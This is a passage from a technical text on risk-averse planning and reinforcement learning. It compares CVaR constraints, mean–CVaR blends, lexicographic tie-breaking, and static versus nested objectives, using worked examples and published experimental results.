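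Randomising can help when two requirements must be met together, as the five-in-six mixture did under the constraint. *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes through a Distributional Lens* (2022) gives an example with costs that has the same structure but no constraint. One action costs 5 with probability 0.1, another costs 1.4 with probability 0.5, and both otherwise cost nothing. The objective is the larger of two numbers: a blend with weight 0.8 on the mean and 0.2 on the CVaR of the worst 10%, and the CVaR of the worst half. Both actions score 1.4, the first because of the blend and the second because of the CVaR of the worst half. A fair coin flip between them averages each number separately, to 1.12 and 1.2, so it scores 1.2, which is lower than either action's score.

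### Constraint and blend

Each policy is a point on a plot with CVaR on the horizontal axis and the mean on the vertical one. Points with the same blend score lie on a downward-sloping line, which is steeper for larger λ. Maximising the blend means sliding this line up and to the right until it last touches a policy. C is at (−120, 89) and Idle at (0, 0), and the segment between them has a mean of 74.2 at a CVaR of −100. B lies below it, at 42.5, so the sliding line always reaches C or Idle last. Maximising the mean under a CVaR constraint instead selects the highest point on or to the right of a vertical line at the threshold, so it can select policies like B that lie below such a segment.

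Conversely, any policy that a blend with λ below 1 selects also solves a constrained problem, with the threshold set at that policy's own CVaR. If another policy met this threshold and had a higher mean, its blend score would also be higher, so the blend would have selected it instead.

Methods for solving a constrained problem usually optimise the blend along the way. Chow and Ghavamzadeh minimise the mean cost subject to a limit on CVaR by adding a penalty for exceeding the limit, multiplied by a number μ that the method adjusts. For a fixed μ, this is a blend with μ = λ/(1 − λ). They look for a saddle point, which is a policy and a multiplier that are each the best response to the other. No saddle point exists with only the four policies and the limit at −100. For μ below 89/120, or about 0.74, the best response is C, which breaks the limit, so the method raises μ. Above that value, the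 best response is Idle, which leaves the limit slack, so the method lowers μ. It therefore switches between C and Idle and never selects B. The five-in-six mixture would complete a saddle point, if the method can represent it.

In portfolio theory the two approaches are much closer. According to *Portfolio Optimization with Spectral Measures of Risk* (Acerbi and Simonetti, 2002), the portfolios that efficiently trade off the mean against a spectral risk measure are the ones that optimise some weighted sum of the two. This works for portfolios and not for policies because an investor can own half of one portfolio and half of another, while a robot at a junction can't turn half left and half right. The mean of the combined portfolio is the average of the two means, and by the second and third coherence conditions its CVaR is at least the average of the two CVaRs. The efficient frontier is therefore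 concave.

Tselishchev shows that combining positions never gives a lower CVaR than mixing their distributions in the same proportions. Similarly, *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) proves that, for a wide class of risk measures including CVaR, choosing portfolio weights at random never beats holding the average weights. For example, C at half size returns −60 in an accident and 50 otherwise. At α = 0.05, it has the same mean (44.5) and CVaR (−60) as the coin flip. At α = 0.1, its CVaR is −5, compared with −30 for the coin flip. If an operator can scale C down in this way, B is no longer attractive and randomizing is unnecessary.

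Each approach requires the designer to set a number that is difficult to choose. Rigter and colleagues object that a CVaR threshold may be infeasible, or may produce a different degree of caution from the one intended. Under a constraint, safety beyond the threshold also doesn't count in a policy's favor. If a fifth policy had a mean of 42.4 and a CVaR of −10, the constraint at −100 would still select B, which is a tenth of a point better in the mean but 90 points worse in the tail. Any blend with λ above about 0.001 would rank the fifth policy above B. The constraint is the better choice when the threshold marks a real limit, such as the point at which a debt becomes unpayable, and the blend is better when every further improvement in the tail has some value.

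### Letting λ approach 1

The mean has no influence at λ = 1, but at any λ below 1 it breaks ties between policies with equal CVaR. This suggests that a blend with λ very close to 1 acts like the lexicographic rule, and with finitely many policies it makes exactly the same choice.

Let S be the policy that the lexicographic rule selects. Any other policy with the same CVaR has no higher mean, so it can't score higher than S. A policy P with a lower CVaR scores below S when

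$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} > \frac{E[R_P]-E[R_S]}{\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R_S)-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R_P)}.$$

The denominator is positive, so the right-hand side is finite. Since there are finitely many policies, these values have a maximum, and any λ above the corresponding threshold works against all of them. The same λ works if we also allow randomizing between policies, because a mixture never scores higher than the best policy in it.

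If Idle isn't available, S is B and its rival is C. The right-hand side is (89 − 42.5)/20 = 2.325, so B wins once λ exceeds about 0.70. With Idle available, S is Idle and the threshold is the 0.43 found earlier.

Rigter and colleagues prefer the lexicographic rule partly because a weighted sum may accept a worse CVaR in exchange for a better mean. In a finite problem, a large enough λ prevents this, but finding one requires knowing the means and CVaRs of the competing policies, and the required value can be inconveniently close to 1. If C returned −100.1 in an accident instead of −120, and Idle were unavailable, λ would have to exceed 0.9979 for B to win. At that λ, the blend scores of A and B differ by only a tenth of a point, even though their means are 47.5 points apart. A program that estimates CVaR from a few hundred sampled episodes would have trouble detecting that difference. Computing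 in two stages, first CVaR and then the mean, avoids combining them into one number.

With infinitely many policies, there may be no suitable λ. For example, suppose there is a policy for each x between 0 and 1, with mean x and CVaR −x². The lexicographic rule chooses x = 0. The blend (1 − λ)x − λx² is largest at x = (1 − λ)/(2λ), or at 1 if that is smaller. This value approaches 0 as λ approaches 1, but is above 0 for every λ below 1.

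### All or nothing

The third coherence condition has an awkward consequence when a policy decides how much to stake. Let W be the return of a bet per unit staked. Staking x units returns xW, and

$$J_\lambda(xW) = x\,J_\lambda(W).$$

The score is linear in the stake. If J(W) is positive, the largest permitted stake is best, and if it is negative, the best stake is zero. An intermediate stake is optimal only if J(W) is zero, in which case every stake has the same score.

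Take a single round of the Betting Game with a stake of one unit. The mean is 0.7 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.95. For α up to 0.25 the tail contains nothing but losses, so CVaR is −1 and

$$J_\lambda(W) = 0.95\,(1-\lambda) - \lambda = 0.95 - 1.95\,\lambda.$$

This changes sign at λ ≈ 0.49. Maximizing the blend means staking the maximum allowed at λ = 0.48 and nothing at λ = 0.5, and no setting of λ and α produces a moderate bet. Within this range, α makes no difference. A larger α brings some wins into the tail and moves the switching point, to λ ≈ 0.59 at α = 0.3. At α = 0.5, CVaR is zero, and every λ below 1 leads to the maximum stake.

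Choosing different spectral weights doesn't help, because every coherent measure scales with the stake, but constraining CVaR does. If CVaR must be at least −2, the largest permitted stake is 2 units at any α up to 0.25, and that stake has the highest mean of those permitted. In the plot of mean against CVaR, all the possible stakes lie on one straight line. A constraint can select any point on that line, while maximising a weighted sum of the kind Acerbi and Simonetti use selects an end, except at the one λ where all the stakes tie. The weighted sum can match a constrained optimum only at that λ, and another criterion is then needed to choose among the stakes. Subtracting a multiple k of the variance from the mean also gives a moderate stake, about 1.9 units for k = 0.05, because variance grows with the square of the stake, though this objective counts the tenfold win as a risk.

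Brandtner (2013), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk, spectral risk measures and (non-)diversification in portfolio selection problems*, found the same tendency in investment. He compared investors who maximise a combination of the mean and a spectral risk measure with investors who trade the mean against variance. The spectral investors tend towards *corner solutions*, putting everything into one option. If a risk-free asset exists, diversification is never optimal for them, and without one they diversify only to a limited extent. When an investor puts a share x in a given risky portfolio and the rest in the safe asset, the return is the safe rate plus x times the portfolio's excess over it. The score is therefore linear in x, which explains the corner solution for this split.

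The blend can, however, strongly favour spreading money over several independent risks. If half the stake goes on each of two independent copies of C, both have an accident with probability 0.0025 (a return of −120), one does with probability 0.095 (a return of −10), and otherwise the return is 100. The mean stays at 89, while the 5% CVaR rises from −120 to −15.5. At λ = 0.5 the pair scores 36.75, whereas a single C scores −15.5 and ranks below Idle. When the total stake is flexible, maximising the blend still means staking everything or nothing on the pair, but now it means staking everything for any λ up to 0.85.

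Evidence from hedge-fund returns also suggests that there is no general bias against diversification. *Spectral risk measures and portfolio selection* (2008) optimised portfolios under risk constraints instead of blending risk with return. Measures that emphasise large losses led to slightly more diversified portfolios. Measures based mainly on the worst case favoured the funds with the smallest tails, which reduced the role of diversification.

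## Calculations in known models: using the mean to break ties

Rigter and colleagues apply the lexicographic rule directly instead of searching for a blend with λ close enough to 1. Their algorithm takes a Markov decision process whose costs and probabilities are fully known, looks for the best CVaR, and then lowers the mean cost without worsening the CVaR. To their knowledge, they were the first to do this for CVaR and the mean in sequential problems. They work with costs, so for most of this section lower is better and the tail holds the highest costs. The tail fraction is still α.

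### Good luck and indifference

Policies A and B tied because we gave them the same accident, but sequential problems can produce ties without our building them in. In form 2, the CVaR of a total cost C is the minimum over z of z + E[(C − z)⁺]/α, which is attained at the VaR. If we fix z at that value, the objective compares policies only by their expected excess over z, and how much a decision affects that excess depends on what has happened so far in the run.

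After enough bad luck, the total is certain to end above z. The excess is then the total minus z, so minimising the expected excess means minimising the expected remaining cost, and a CVaR-optimal policy behaves like a mean-optimal one. After enough good luck, there are ways to finish that can't take the total above z. All of them have zero excess, so the choice between them doesn't affect CVaR, however much their means differ. A tie exists whenever a CVaR-optimal policy can reach a point with two such ways to finish.

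The small decision problem by Rigter and colleagues, described earlier, is an example. Nine runs in ten reach a good state and the rest reach a bad one. The best CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10. In the good state, the choice is between actions c, d and e. Some runs cost 20 after c, but none cost more than 10 after d or e, and d has a lower mean than e. The costs below are made up to fit that description, with a cost of exactly 10 in the bad state.

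| Action in the good state | Cost after it | Mean cost of the policy | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c | 20 (10% of the time) or 0 | 2.8 | 19 |
| d | 10 (10% of the time) or 2 | 3.52 | 10 |
| e | always 5 | 5.5 | 10 |

Action c has the best mean but nearly doubles the CVaR. The other two tie at 10, and the lexicographic rule picks d.

### The algorithm

The first stage uses an algorithm that Chow, Tamar and colleagues published in 2015. It turns form 3 into a game that the opponent plays one step at a time. The state s gains a second component, a budget y, which starts at α. After the agent chooses an action a, the opponent multiplies the probability of each possible next state s′ by a number ξ(s′) between 0 and 1/y, keeping the total probability at one. The budget in s′ is then yξ(s′). Since the budget can never exceed 1, the multipliers along a whole run have a product of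 at most 1/α, which is the cap in form 3. Writing C(s, a) for the cost of an action and T for the true transition probabilities, the planner solves

$$V(s,y) = \min_a \Big[\, C(s,a) + \max_{\xi} \sum_{s'} \xi(s')\,T(s' \mid s,a)\,V\big(s', y\,\xi(s')\big) \Big].$$

In the example, the opponent's multiplier for the good state is 0, so the budget there is also 0. A budget of 0 puts no limit on the multipliers, so from that state on the equation minimizes the worst possible cost. It therefore selects e, whose worst cost is 5, over d, whose worst cost is 10. CVaR is indifferent between the two, so the extra caution comes only from how the equation breaks the tie.

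The second stage replaces that choice. During a run, the program keeps track of the opponent's multipliers, and as soon as the run enters a state with a multiplier of 0, it switches to another policy. To build this policy, the planner first computes the lowest worst-case cost from each state, assuming that every transition goes as badly as it can:

$$V_{\text{worst}}(s) = \min_a Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a), \qquad Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) = C(s,a) + \max_{s'\,:\,T(s'\mid s,a)>0} V_{\text{worst}}(s').$$

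If the run has cost c so far, an action is permitted only when

$$c + Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha.$$

The planner uses ordinary value iteration, on states that include the running cost c, to find the policy with the lowest expected cost among those that use only permitted actions. After any permitted action, the planner can still switch to the worst-case policy and finish within the VaR, so there is always another permitted action until the end.

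Form 2 shows that the switch doesn't increase the CVaR. Let z be the VaR of the original policy. Runs that switch end at or below z, so they contribute no excess over z, and the other runs are unchanged. The expected excess over z is therefore no larger than before, and neither is the CVaR. If the original policy was optimal, the CVaR can't fall either, so it stays the same.

### Four test problems

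Rigter and colleagues compared three policies on four problems: the CVaR policy from the first stage alone, the same policy with tie-breaking, and the policy with the best mean.

- **Inventory control.** A shop orders stock over ten stages and can hold 20 units. A unit costs 1 to buy, sells for 3 and costs 1 per stage to keep. Demand drifts up or down by as much as 5 units at each stage. The total cost is 400 minus the profit.
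- **Treasure search.** A submarine has 15 steps to reach one of several treasures, and the more valuable ones are further away. Each step costs 5 and sometimes goes off course. The final cost is 500 minus the value of the treasure.
- **Road navigation.** A vehicle crosses Los Angeles on a network built from 263 freeway traffic sensors, with some extra probability of severe jams. The cost is the journey time in minutes.
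- **The Betting Game.** This is the ten-round game described earlier. The cost is 100 minus the player's final amount of money.

Each policy was run 20,000 times. Each group of three figures below gives the results for the CVaR policy, the tie-breaking policy and the mean-optimal policy, in that order.

| Problem | α | CVaR of the cost | Mean cost | Share of the gap in mean cost closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
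| Inventory control | 0.02 | 386.5 / 386.9 / 416.4 | 286.2 / 250.4 / 235.6 | 71% |
| Treasure search | 0.02 | 502.3 / 503.0 / 575.0 | 402.7 / 352.1 / 315.2 | 58% |
| Road navigation | 0.02 | 210.2 / 211.2 / 316.0 | 167.4 / 164.1 / 120.2 | 7% |
| Betting Game | 0.02 | 95 / 95 / 100 | 95 / 95 / 58.3 | 0% |
| Inventory control | 0.2 | 360.7 / 360.3 / 370.5 | 272.5 / 250.1 / 235.6 | 61% |
| Treasure search | 0.2 | 422.3 / 422.8 / 453.1 | 349.5 / 340.1 / 315.2 | 27% |
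| Road navigation | 0.2 | 172.1 / 171.6 / 217.9 | 134.1 / 132.8 / 120.2 | 10% |
| Betting Game | 0.2 | 92.0 / 91.9 / 97.4 | 83.0 / 75.6 / 58.3 | 30% |

The last column is the drop in mean cost from tie-breaking, divided by the gap in mean cost between the CVaR policy and the mean-optimal one. For inventory control at α = 0.02, this is (286.18 − 250.38)/(286.18 − 235.62), or about 71%. We shouldn't expect 100%, because part of the gap is necessary for a better tail. The rest is average performance that the CVaR policy gives up without improving the tail.

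In the inventory problem, most of the average profit that the CVaR policy gives up is lost unnecessarily. The mean-optimal shop earns about 164 on average and loses about 16 in its worst 2% of runs. The CVaR policy turns that loss into a profit of about 14, but its average profit is only 114. Tie-breaking keeps the tail profit at about 13 and raises the average to 150. In the treasure search, the mean-optimal submarine's CVaR of 575 is the highest cost possible (15 steps at 5 each, plus 500), so in its worst 2% of runs it always runs out of time with nothing. Avoiding this raises the average cost considerably, but more than half of the increase under the CVaR policy is unnecessary.

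The gain in road navigation is small, about three minutes on a journey of nearly three hours. In his thesis, Rigter reports no gain for some pairs of start and destination. The method helps only if a run can reach a point where some alternative is *guaranteed* to finish within the VaR. Gains are probably small or absent because a jam remains possible on most of the roads ahead, so a faster route can be guaranteed to finish within the VaR only late in the journey, if at all.

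Optimizing CVaR usually takes more computing time than breaking ties. Tie-breaking added between 5% and 31% to the planning time in three of the problems, and 147% in inventory control. In the Betting Game, finding the mean-optimal policy took 35 seconds, finding the CVaR policy took 6,215 seconds, and tie-breaking added 311 seconds.

### Why the player still doesn't bet

At α = 0.02, neither CVaR policy ever bets. Tie-breaking can only take effect in a run that has gone well, and a player who never bets has no such runs. The VaR is a cost of 95, which means finishing with the 5 units the player started with. A player who bets with 5 units could lose that bet and every later one, so no bet passes the filter.

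At α = 0.2 the CVaR policy does bet. A jackpot on a 5-unit bet takes the player from 5 units to 55, and even nine further losses of 5 would leave 10. Rigter and colleagues explain that after a jackpot the final amount is usually no longer at risk of falling below the VaR. The plain CVaR policy stops betting at this point, while the tie-breaking policy bets aggressively, which raises the average final amount from 17 to 24.

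### Choosing among equals too early

Rigter and colleagues' algorithm can miss the policy with the best mean among those with the best CVaR, even if every computation is exact, although they state that it finds this policy. The algorithm starts from whichever CVaR-optimal policy the first stage returns and changes it only after a step to which the opponent gives zero probability, so it can't undo an earlier choice.

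For example, suppose the first move commits a robot to either policy A or policy B. The two have the same CVaR at α = 0.05, so the first stage may return either. If it returns A, the second stage has no decisions left to change, so it keeps A, whose mean is 47.5 points lower than B's. The percentages in the table may therefore understate what the lexicographic rule could achieve.

Ties can be broken exactly. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the standard way to minimise the expected excess over a fixed z in a known model, which is to run value iteration on an augmented version of the problem. Expectations are strictly monotone, so a policy minimises the expected excess only if it chooses a minimising action in every state it can reach. A second pass can therefore minimise the mean using only these minimising actions, without excluding any policy that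 is optimal for that z. Repeating both passes for each z that attains the best CVaR covers every CVaR-optimal policy, because the VaR of each one is among those values. With A and B, both first moves are available in the second pass, which picks B.

The tie-breaking stage has to track the running cost anyway, so the difficulty of tracking it is a weak reason to avoid this approach here. Researchers have often avoided it because the running cost is continuous and has no natural bound, while the budget y always lies between 0 and 1.

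### The flaw in the underlying game

The first stage has a more serious problem. Hau and colleagues proved that the game of Chow, Tamar and colleagues does not always give the best CVaR, however finely one divides the budget. They list several algorithms with this flaw. The tie-breaking method isn't among them, but it relies on the result they disproved.

Their counterexample uses returns and α = 0.5. A run starts in one of two states with equal probability. The second state always returns 10. In the first, the agent can play safe and get 0, or gamble and get −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. Playing safe gives the best CVaR, which is 0. Gambling gives −14, because the worst half of the runs consists of the −50s (20% of all runs) and some of the 10s (30%).

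Now let the opponent put probability p on the first state. The two choices are then worth

$$\text{safe: } 10-10p, \qquad \text{gamble: } \max\{10-60p,\; 90p-50\}.$$

If the agent commits to the gamble, the opponent sets p = 0.4 and the value is −14. If the agent commits to playing safe, the opponent sets p = 1 and the value is 0. In the game, however, the agent's action can depend on the budget, which reveals p, so the agent can play safe when p is below 0.6 and gamble when it is above. The opponent's best reply is p = 0.6, which gives a value of 4. No real policy achieves this value, because the opponent is only a device for computing CVaR and a real decision-maker never observes p.

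The error can also lead to a bad policy. In another of their examples, again with α = 0.5, one action has a CVaR of 50, but the game always selects an action with a CVaR of 0 instead, while computing a value of 100. Changing one reward in the example can make the loss arbitrarily large.

Godbout and Durand traced the error to the game's use of a policy that is a table of actions indexed by state and budget. A correct evaluation may require the opponent to reach a state with a particular budget, but at that budget the table may prescribe a different action from the one whose runs the opponent needs to reweight. They prove that the computed CVaR is never worse than the policy's true CVaR. They also show that for α equal to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in the same problem, the optimal policies take three different actions in the same state at the same budget, so no single table can be right for all three.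 They advise solving separately for the tail fraction that matters.

The tie-breaking method's first-stage policy may therefore not be CVaR-optimal, and a multiplier of 0 doesn't reliably show that a run has left the tail. Rigter and colleagues' proof that a safe continuation exists at that point depends on the faulty equality.

The argument from form 2 still holds because it doesn't depend on the game. Whatever policy we start from, switching to a continuation that is certain to finish within that policy's own VaR can't make its CVaR worse. The argument also suggests switching as soon as c + V_worst(s) is at or below the VaR, which is a more reliable trigger than the opponent's multipliers. If the starting policy is CVaR-optimal, we lose nothing by switching then. Such a policy can't risk exceeding the VaR when a safe continuation is available, since taking the safe one would improve its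 CVaR, so its own continuation is among those the second stage considers. If the starting policy isn't optimal, the switch may improve its tail, but possibly worsen its mean.

The experimental results are mostly valid too. The figures in the table are measurements from simulated runs and don't depend on the game's value being correct. Tie-breaking did lower the mean cost at about the same CVaR. The results don't establish whether 386, for example, is the best CVaR that any inventory policy can reach. With costs, the game's value is never higher than the best possible CVaR, which is never higher than the CVaR of any policy. So if the game's value matches a policy's measured CVaR, that policy is optimal, up to sampling and numerical error. The published results include the measured CVaRs but not the game's values, so readers can't make this comparison.

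### Estimating the VaR

The filter requires the VaR of the first-stage policy. Computing it exactly would mean searching an enormous number of possible runs, so Rigter and colleagues simulate the policy many times and estimate the VaR with the sample quantile.

If the estimate is too low, the CVaR does not get worse, but the filter rejects some actions it should have allowed. It may reject all of them, leaving the program nothing to switch to. If the estimate is too high by δ, some runs may end as much as δ above the true VaR. Evaluating form 2 at the estimated value shows that the CVaR then rises by at most δ. An error of three minutes in a journey's VaR can therefore worsen its CVaR by at most three minutes, and usually by less.

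Atoms in the cost distribution cause a different difficulty, because they can leave more than one valid VaR. In the example with actions c, d and e, the first stage picks e, so 90% of runs cost 5 and 10% cost 10. At α = 0.1, every number from 5 to 10 is a valid VaR. The formula that Rigter and colleagues give takes the lowest, but a threshold of 5 would rule out d, which the rule ought to find. Their discussion of the example uses 10. A simulation would estimate the VaR as 10 in about half of all samples, when slightly more than 10% of the runs pass through the bad state, and as 5 in the rest. The proof works for any valid VaR, so a planner should use the highest, which leaves the most freedom to improve the mean.

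Numerical approximation matters less in the second stage than in the first. Rigter and colleagues solve the game at 30 values of the budget and the tie-breaking problem at 100 values of the running cost, and interpolate between those values. Errors in solving the game can produce a worse starting policy. Errors in solving the tie-breaking problem can make a permitted action look better or worse than it is, but they can't push a run past the threshold if the program checks the filter against the actual running cost.

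### Ties need a tolerance

As stated, the rule compares means only when the CVaRs are exactly equal, which estimates almost never are. In the inventory problem at α = 0.02, the measured CVaR was 386.49 for the plain CVaR policy and 386.92 for the policy with tie-breaking. Someone applying the lexicographic rule literally to these estimates would choose the plain policy because its CVaR is better by 0.43, even though its mean is worse by 36.

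The standard errors of the two figures are 0.23 and 0.24. If the simulated runs were independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.33, so chance could easily produce a difference of 0.43. Chance could also explain the differences in the other problems. At α = 0.02, the tie-breaking policy looks slightly worse in three of the four problems, but never by more than 1.3 standard errors, and at α = 0.2 it looks slightly better in three of the four. The data are consistent with no change in CVaR, but they don't rule out a small loss. In road navigation at α = 0.02, the CVaR could plausibly be almost five minutes worse, which is more than the three-minute gain in the mean.

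In practice, the rule is to find the best estimated CVaR, keep every policy within a tolerance ε of it, and choose the one with the best mean. Two standard errors of the difference is a reasonable starting point for ε. This is about 0.7 in the inventory problem and about four minutes in road navigation. With these values, the rule picks the tie-breaking policy in both. Reducing ε takes a lot of simulation, because at α = 0.02 only 400 of the 20,000 runs count towards the CVaR. A tolerance of one minute in road navigation would take about 300,000 runs of each policy. When there are many candidates, the best estimate is likely to be best partly by chance, so it is worth simulating the leading candidates again before comparing them.

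The tolerance should be measured from the best CVaR found, not from the current policy's CVaR. Suppose a learning program accepts any change that improves the mean and worsens the current policy's CVaR by less than ε. Each change counts as a tie, but after a hundred changes the CVaR may have worsened by almost 100ε.

Some tolerance is arguably justified even when every number is exact. Suppose a faster road has a one-in-a-million chance of a jam that would make the journey an hour longer than the VaR. By form 2, taking it raises the CVaR at α = 0.02 by at most 60 × 0.000001/0.02 = 0.003 minutes, or about a fifth of a second. The exact rule excludes the road even if it saves half an hour on an ordinary day. Few people would defend that choice, and such small risks may account for much of the gap that remained after tie-breaking in road navigation.

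Once ε exceeds the noise in the estimates, however, the rule stops breaking ties and becomes a constraint that CVaR stay within ε of its best achievable value. Like any CVaR constraint, it accepts a worse tail for a better mean. In the Betting Game at α = 0.02, a tolerance of one unit of money would permit a single one-unit bet, which lowers the CVaR of the final amount from 5 to 4 and raises the mean to 5.95. The player could then also stake any winnings from that bet. The player now bets, but only because someone has decided that the higher mean is worth a unit of CVaR.

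Rigter saw similar limits in the exact rule. His guarantee requires exact solutions over the whole state space, which approximate methods such as reinforcement learning can't provide. For larger problems, he suggests that weighted combinations of CVaR and the mean, or other risk measures that don't neglect the mean, may be more sensible.

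## Planning over time: computing and using blended objectives

When the blend that Rigter suggests for larger problems applies to the whole return, a planner can optimise it with ordinary methods, without the flawed game behind his tie-breaking algorithm. This section uses returns again, so higher is better until the experiments, which use costs.

### A utility function with a kink

Replacing CVaR in the blend with form 2 gives

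$$J_\lambda(R) = \max_y E[u_y(R)], \qquad u_y(r) = \begin{cases} y + (1-\lambda)(r-y) & \text{if } r \ge y, \\ y - (1-\lambda+\lambda/\alpha)(y-r) & \text{if } r < y. \end{cases}$$

For a fixed benchmark y, the blend is an expected utility. The utility function is two straight lines that meet at y, and their slopes are the weights the blend puts on the body and the tail. At α = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, the slope is 0.5 above y and 10.5 below it.

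The utility depends on the total, so the planner adds the reward collected so far, x, to the state. It then works backwards from the final step T:

$$V_T(s,x) = u_y(x), \qquad V_t(s,x) = \max_a E\big[V_{t+1}(s',\,x+r)\big].$$

The best blend score is the highest value of V₀(s₀, 0) over all y. We can maximise over policies first and then over y because both steps are maximisations.

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria*, used this reduction for pure CVaR, which they call average value at risk. The survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) traces the idea of extending the state to a 1977 paper on expected utility, and reports that Bäuerle and Glauner extended the CVaR method to spectral risk measures in 2021. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) also tracks the accumulated cost to handle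 static risk measures. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for any weighted average of quantiles, a policy needs only the time, the current state and the reward so far from the history.

A single backward pass is enough to search over every benchmark y. Since u_y(r) = y + u₀(r − y), only the gap x − y matters, so the pass computes a value for each possible gap. The value for a given y is then the value at a starting gap of −y, plus y. With discounting, the gap has to be rescaled at each step.

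The search has to cover the whole range of y because the maximum score over several policies need not be concave in y, even though each policy's score is. For example, suppose α = 0.05, λ = 0.5, and the search starts at y = 50. Policy C has an expected utility of −15.5 and Idle has −475, so C is the better policy at that y. Every y from −120 to 100 is optimal for C, including 50. A method that alternates between improving the policy and improving y would therefore stop at C, although Idle scores 0 at y = 0.

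The reward so far can take a continuum of values, and Xia, Yu and Glynn (2023), in *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes*, call the computation intractable for this reason. Rounding the rewards makes the number of values finite. If the planner rounds each of T rewards up to a multiple of η, the return changes by less than Tη, so the resulting policy scores within Tη of the best one. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* recommends η = ε/T to keep the error below ε, which is safe. However, its theorem bounds the loss by η, which is too small. Suppose one policy earns 0.1 in nine of ten steps and nothing in the other, while a second policy earns 0.001 in all ten. With η = 0.1, the rounded totals are 0.9 and 1, so the planner picks the second policy and loses 0.89.

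### What happens past the benchmark

With λ = 1, the slope above y is zero, so a CVaR agent becomes indifferent after enough good luck, like the Betting Game player who stopped betting after a jackpot. For any λ below 1, the slope above y is positive and constant, so an agent that is certain to finish above y maximises the mean, whether λ is 0.1 or 0.99. The tie-breaking algorithm gets similar behaviour by switching to a second policy, whereas here it follows from the objective. An agent that is certain to finish below y also maximises the mean, as it does under pure CVaR, so the agent is cautious only when its choices could leave the total on either side of y.

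In the last round of the Betting Game with y = 5, α = 0.02 and λ = 0.5, the utility has slope 25.5 below y and 0.5 above it. A player with 7 units can lose 2 without going below y. Each of the first two units staked adds 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 to the expected utility. A third would add 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 through possible wins but subtract 0.25 × 25.5, or about 6.4, through possible losses, so the player stakes 2 units. A player with 12 units would stake the maximum of 5. Under pure CVaR, a player with 7 units would be indifferent between all stakes from 0 to 2.

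These intermediate stakes are consistent with the earlier result that maximizing a blend means staking everything or nothing on a single bet. With a single bet, the best benchmark changed with the stake. In the last round of a longer plan, the benchmark y is already fixed, and the player's earlier winnings determine how much they can risk.

The policy therefore depends on past luck that may seem irrelevant. Two delivery robots at the same junction, with the same battery charge and time left, may take different routes because one of them lost points an hour ago. This is reasonable if the total for the whole run is what counts, but hard to justify otherwise.

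### Reapplying the blend at every step

A *nested blend* removes this dependence on the past by applying the trade-off at each step to the value of what follows:

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big\{ (1-\lambda)\,E[r+V_{t+1}(s')] + \lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(r+V_{t+1}(s')\big) \Big\}.$$

There is no benchmark to search over and no running total to store. *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) derives equations of this kind for a general class of step-by-step risk measures and solves them by value iteration. *An Approximate Solution Method for Large Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (Petrik and Subramanian, 2012) develops an approximate method for larger problems and tests it on managing a stock portfolio. The method uses the linear structure of such problems, and Chow and Ghavamzadeh point out that it works only where the controls act linearly.

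The nested blend also breaks ties. In Shapiro and Ugurlu's example, nested CVaR allowed a needlessly high cost in the low-cost branch. With λ below 1, that branch has some weight at every step, so only the lowest cost is optimal.

However, the nested blend is a different objective from the static one. Suppose an agent chooses between C and Idle ten times in a row, with independent accidents, at α = 0.05 and λ = 0.5. At the last step C scores −15.5 and Idle scores 0, so an agent using the nested blend chooses Idle. The future is then worth 0 at the ninth step, so the agent faces the same comparison there and at every earlier step. It therefore chooses Idle all ten times, and would do the same if there were a thousand steps.

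Choosing C all ten times gives a mean total of 890. The worst 5% of cases average about 2.25 accidents, so the CVaR of the total is about 505. The static blend scores this plan at about 697, compared with 0 for staying idle. Unlike the nested blend, it accounts for how independent accidents average out over ten steps.

The two blends also weight bad luck differently. The static blend multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most 10.5. The nested blend can multiply by 10.5 at every step, so the factor can reach about 110 after two bad steps and about 16 billion after ten. If the agent took C every time, ten accidents in a row would have a probability of about one in ten trillion, but the nested blend would weight them as if they happened in 0.16% of runs. α and λ therefore have different effects in the two objectives, and a designer can't carry their values over from one to the other.

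The nested blend does have one clear advantage: the agent never wants to abandon its plan, as it may under the static blend. For example, the static plan of always choosing C has a benchmark of 560. After nine steps without an accident, the total is 900. An accident on the last step would only reduce it to 780, which is above the benchmark, so the plan is still to choose C. But if the operator solves the blend afresh for the one remaining step, Idle scores higher. An operator who uses a static blend therefore has to keep the original benchmark and the running total, and not recalculate from the present.

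A nested blend suits problems where each step's result matters separately, for example because a different person bears each loss. When someone receives the total at the end, the static blend matches their interests better, and the nested blend can be extremely cautious.

### Learning under a CVaR constraint

The penalty method of Chow and Ghavamzadeh also works when the model is unknown. Their limit β applies to CVaR at the 0.9 level, which covers the most expensive 10% of runs. With D for the total discounted cost, ν for the benchmark and μ for the multiplier, their objective is

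$$\max_{\mu \ge 0}\; \min_{\text{policy},\,\nu}\; E[D] + \mu\Big(\nu + \frac{E[(D-\nu)^+]}{0.1} - \beta\Big).$$

Their trajectory-based algorithm samples a batch of complete runs from the current policy and then makes three adjustments.

1. It raises ν if more than 10% of the runs cost more than ν, and lowers it if fewer do. This makes ν follow the VaR.
2. It changes the policy's parameters so that expensive runs become less probable. Every run counts through its cost D, and a run above ν counts for an additional μ/0.1 times its excess.
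3. It raises μ if the estimated CVaR is above β, and lowers it otherwise, though never below zero.

The step sizes shrink at different rates, so that ν moves fastest and μ slowest. The slower quantities are therefore nearly constant during each adjustment. Chow and Ghavamzadeh prove that the algorithm converges to a saddle point that is only locally optimal. Because the algorithm adjusts the benchmark ν in small steps, it may settle on the wrong policy, as a local search could in the example with C and Idle.

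They also give *actor-critic* versions, which learn an estimate of future cost and use it to update the policy at every step instead of waiting for complete runs. These versions need the state to include the running total of costs, which they store as a number that starts at ν and decreases with each cost. They add a penalty if this number is below zero at the end of the run.

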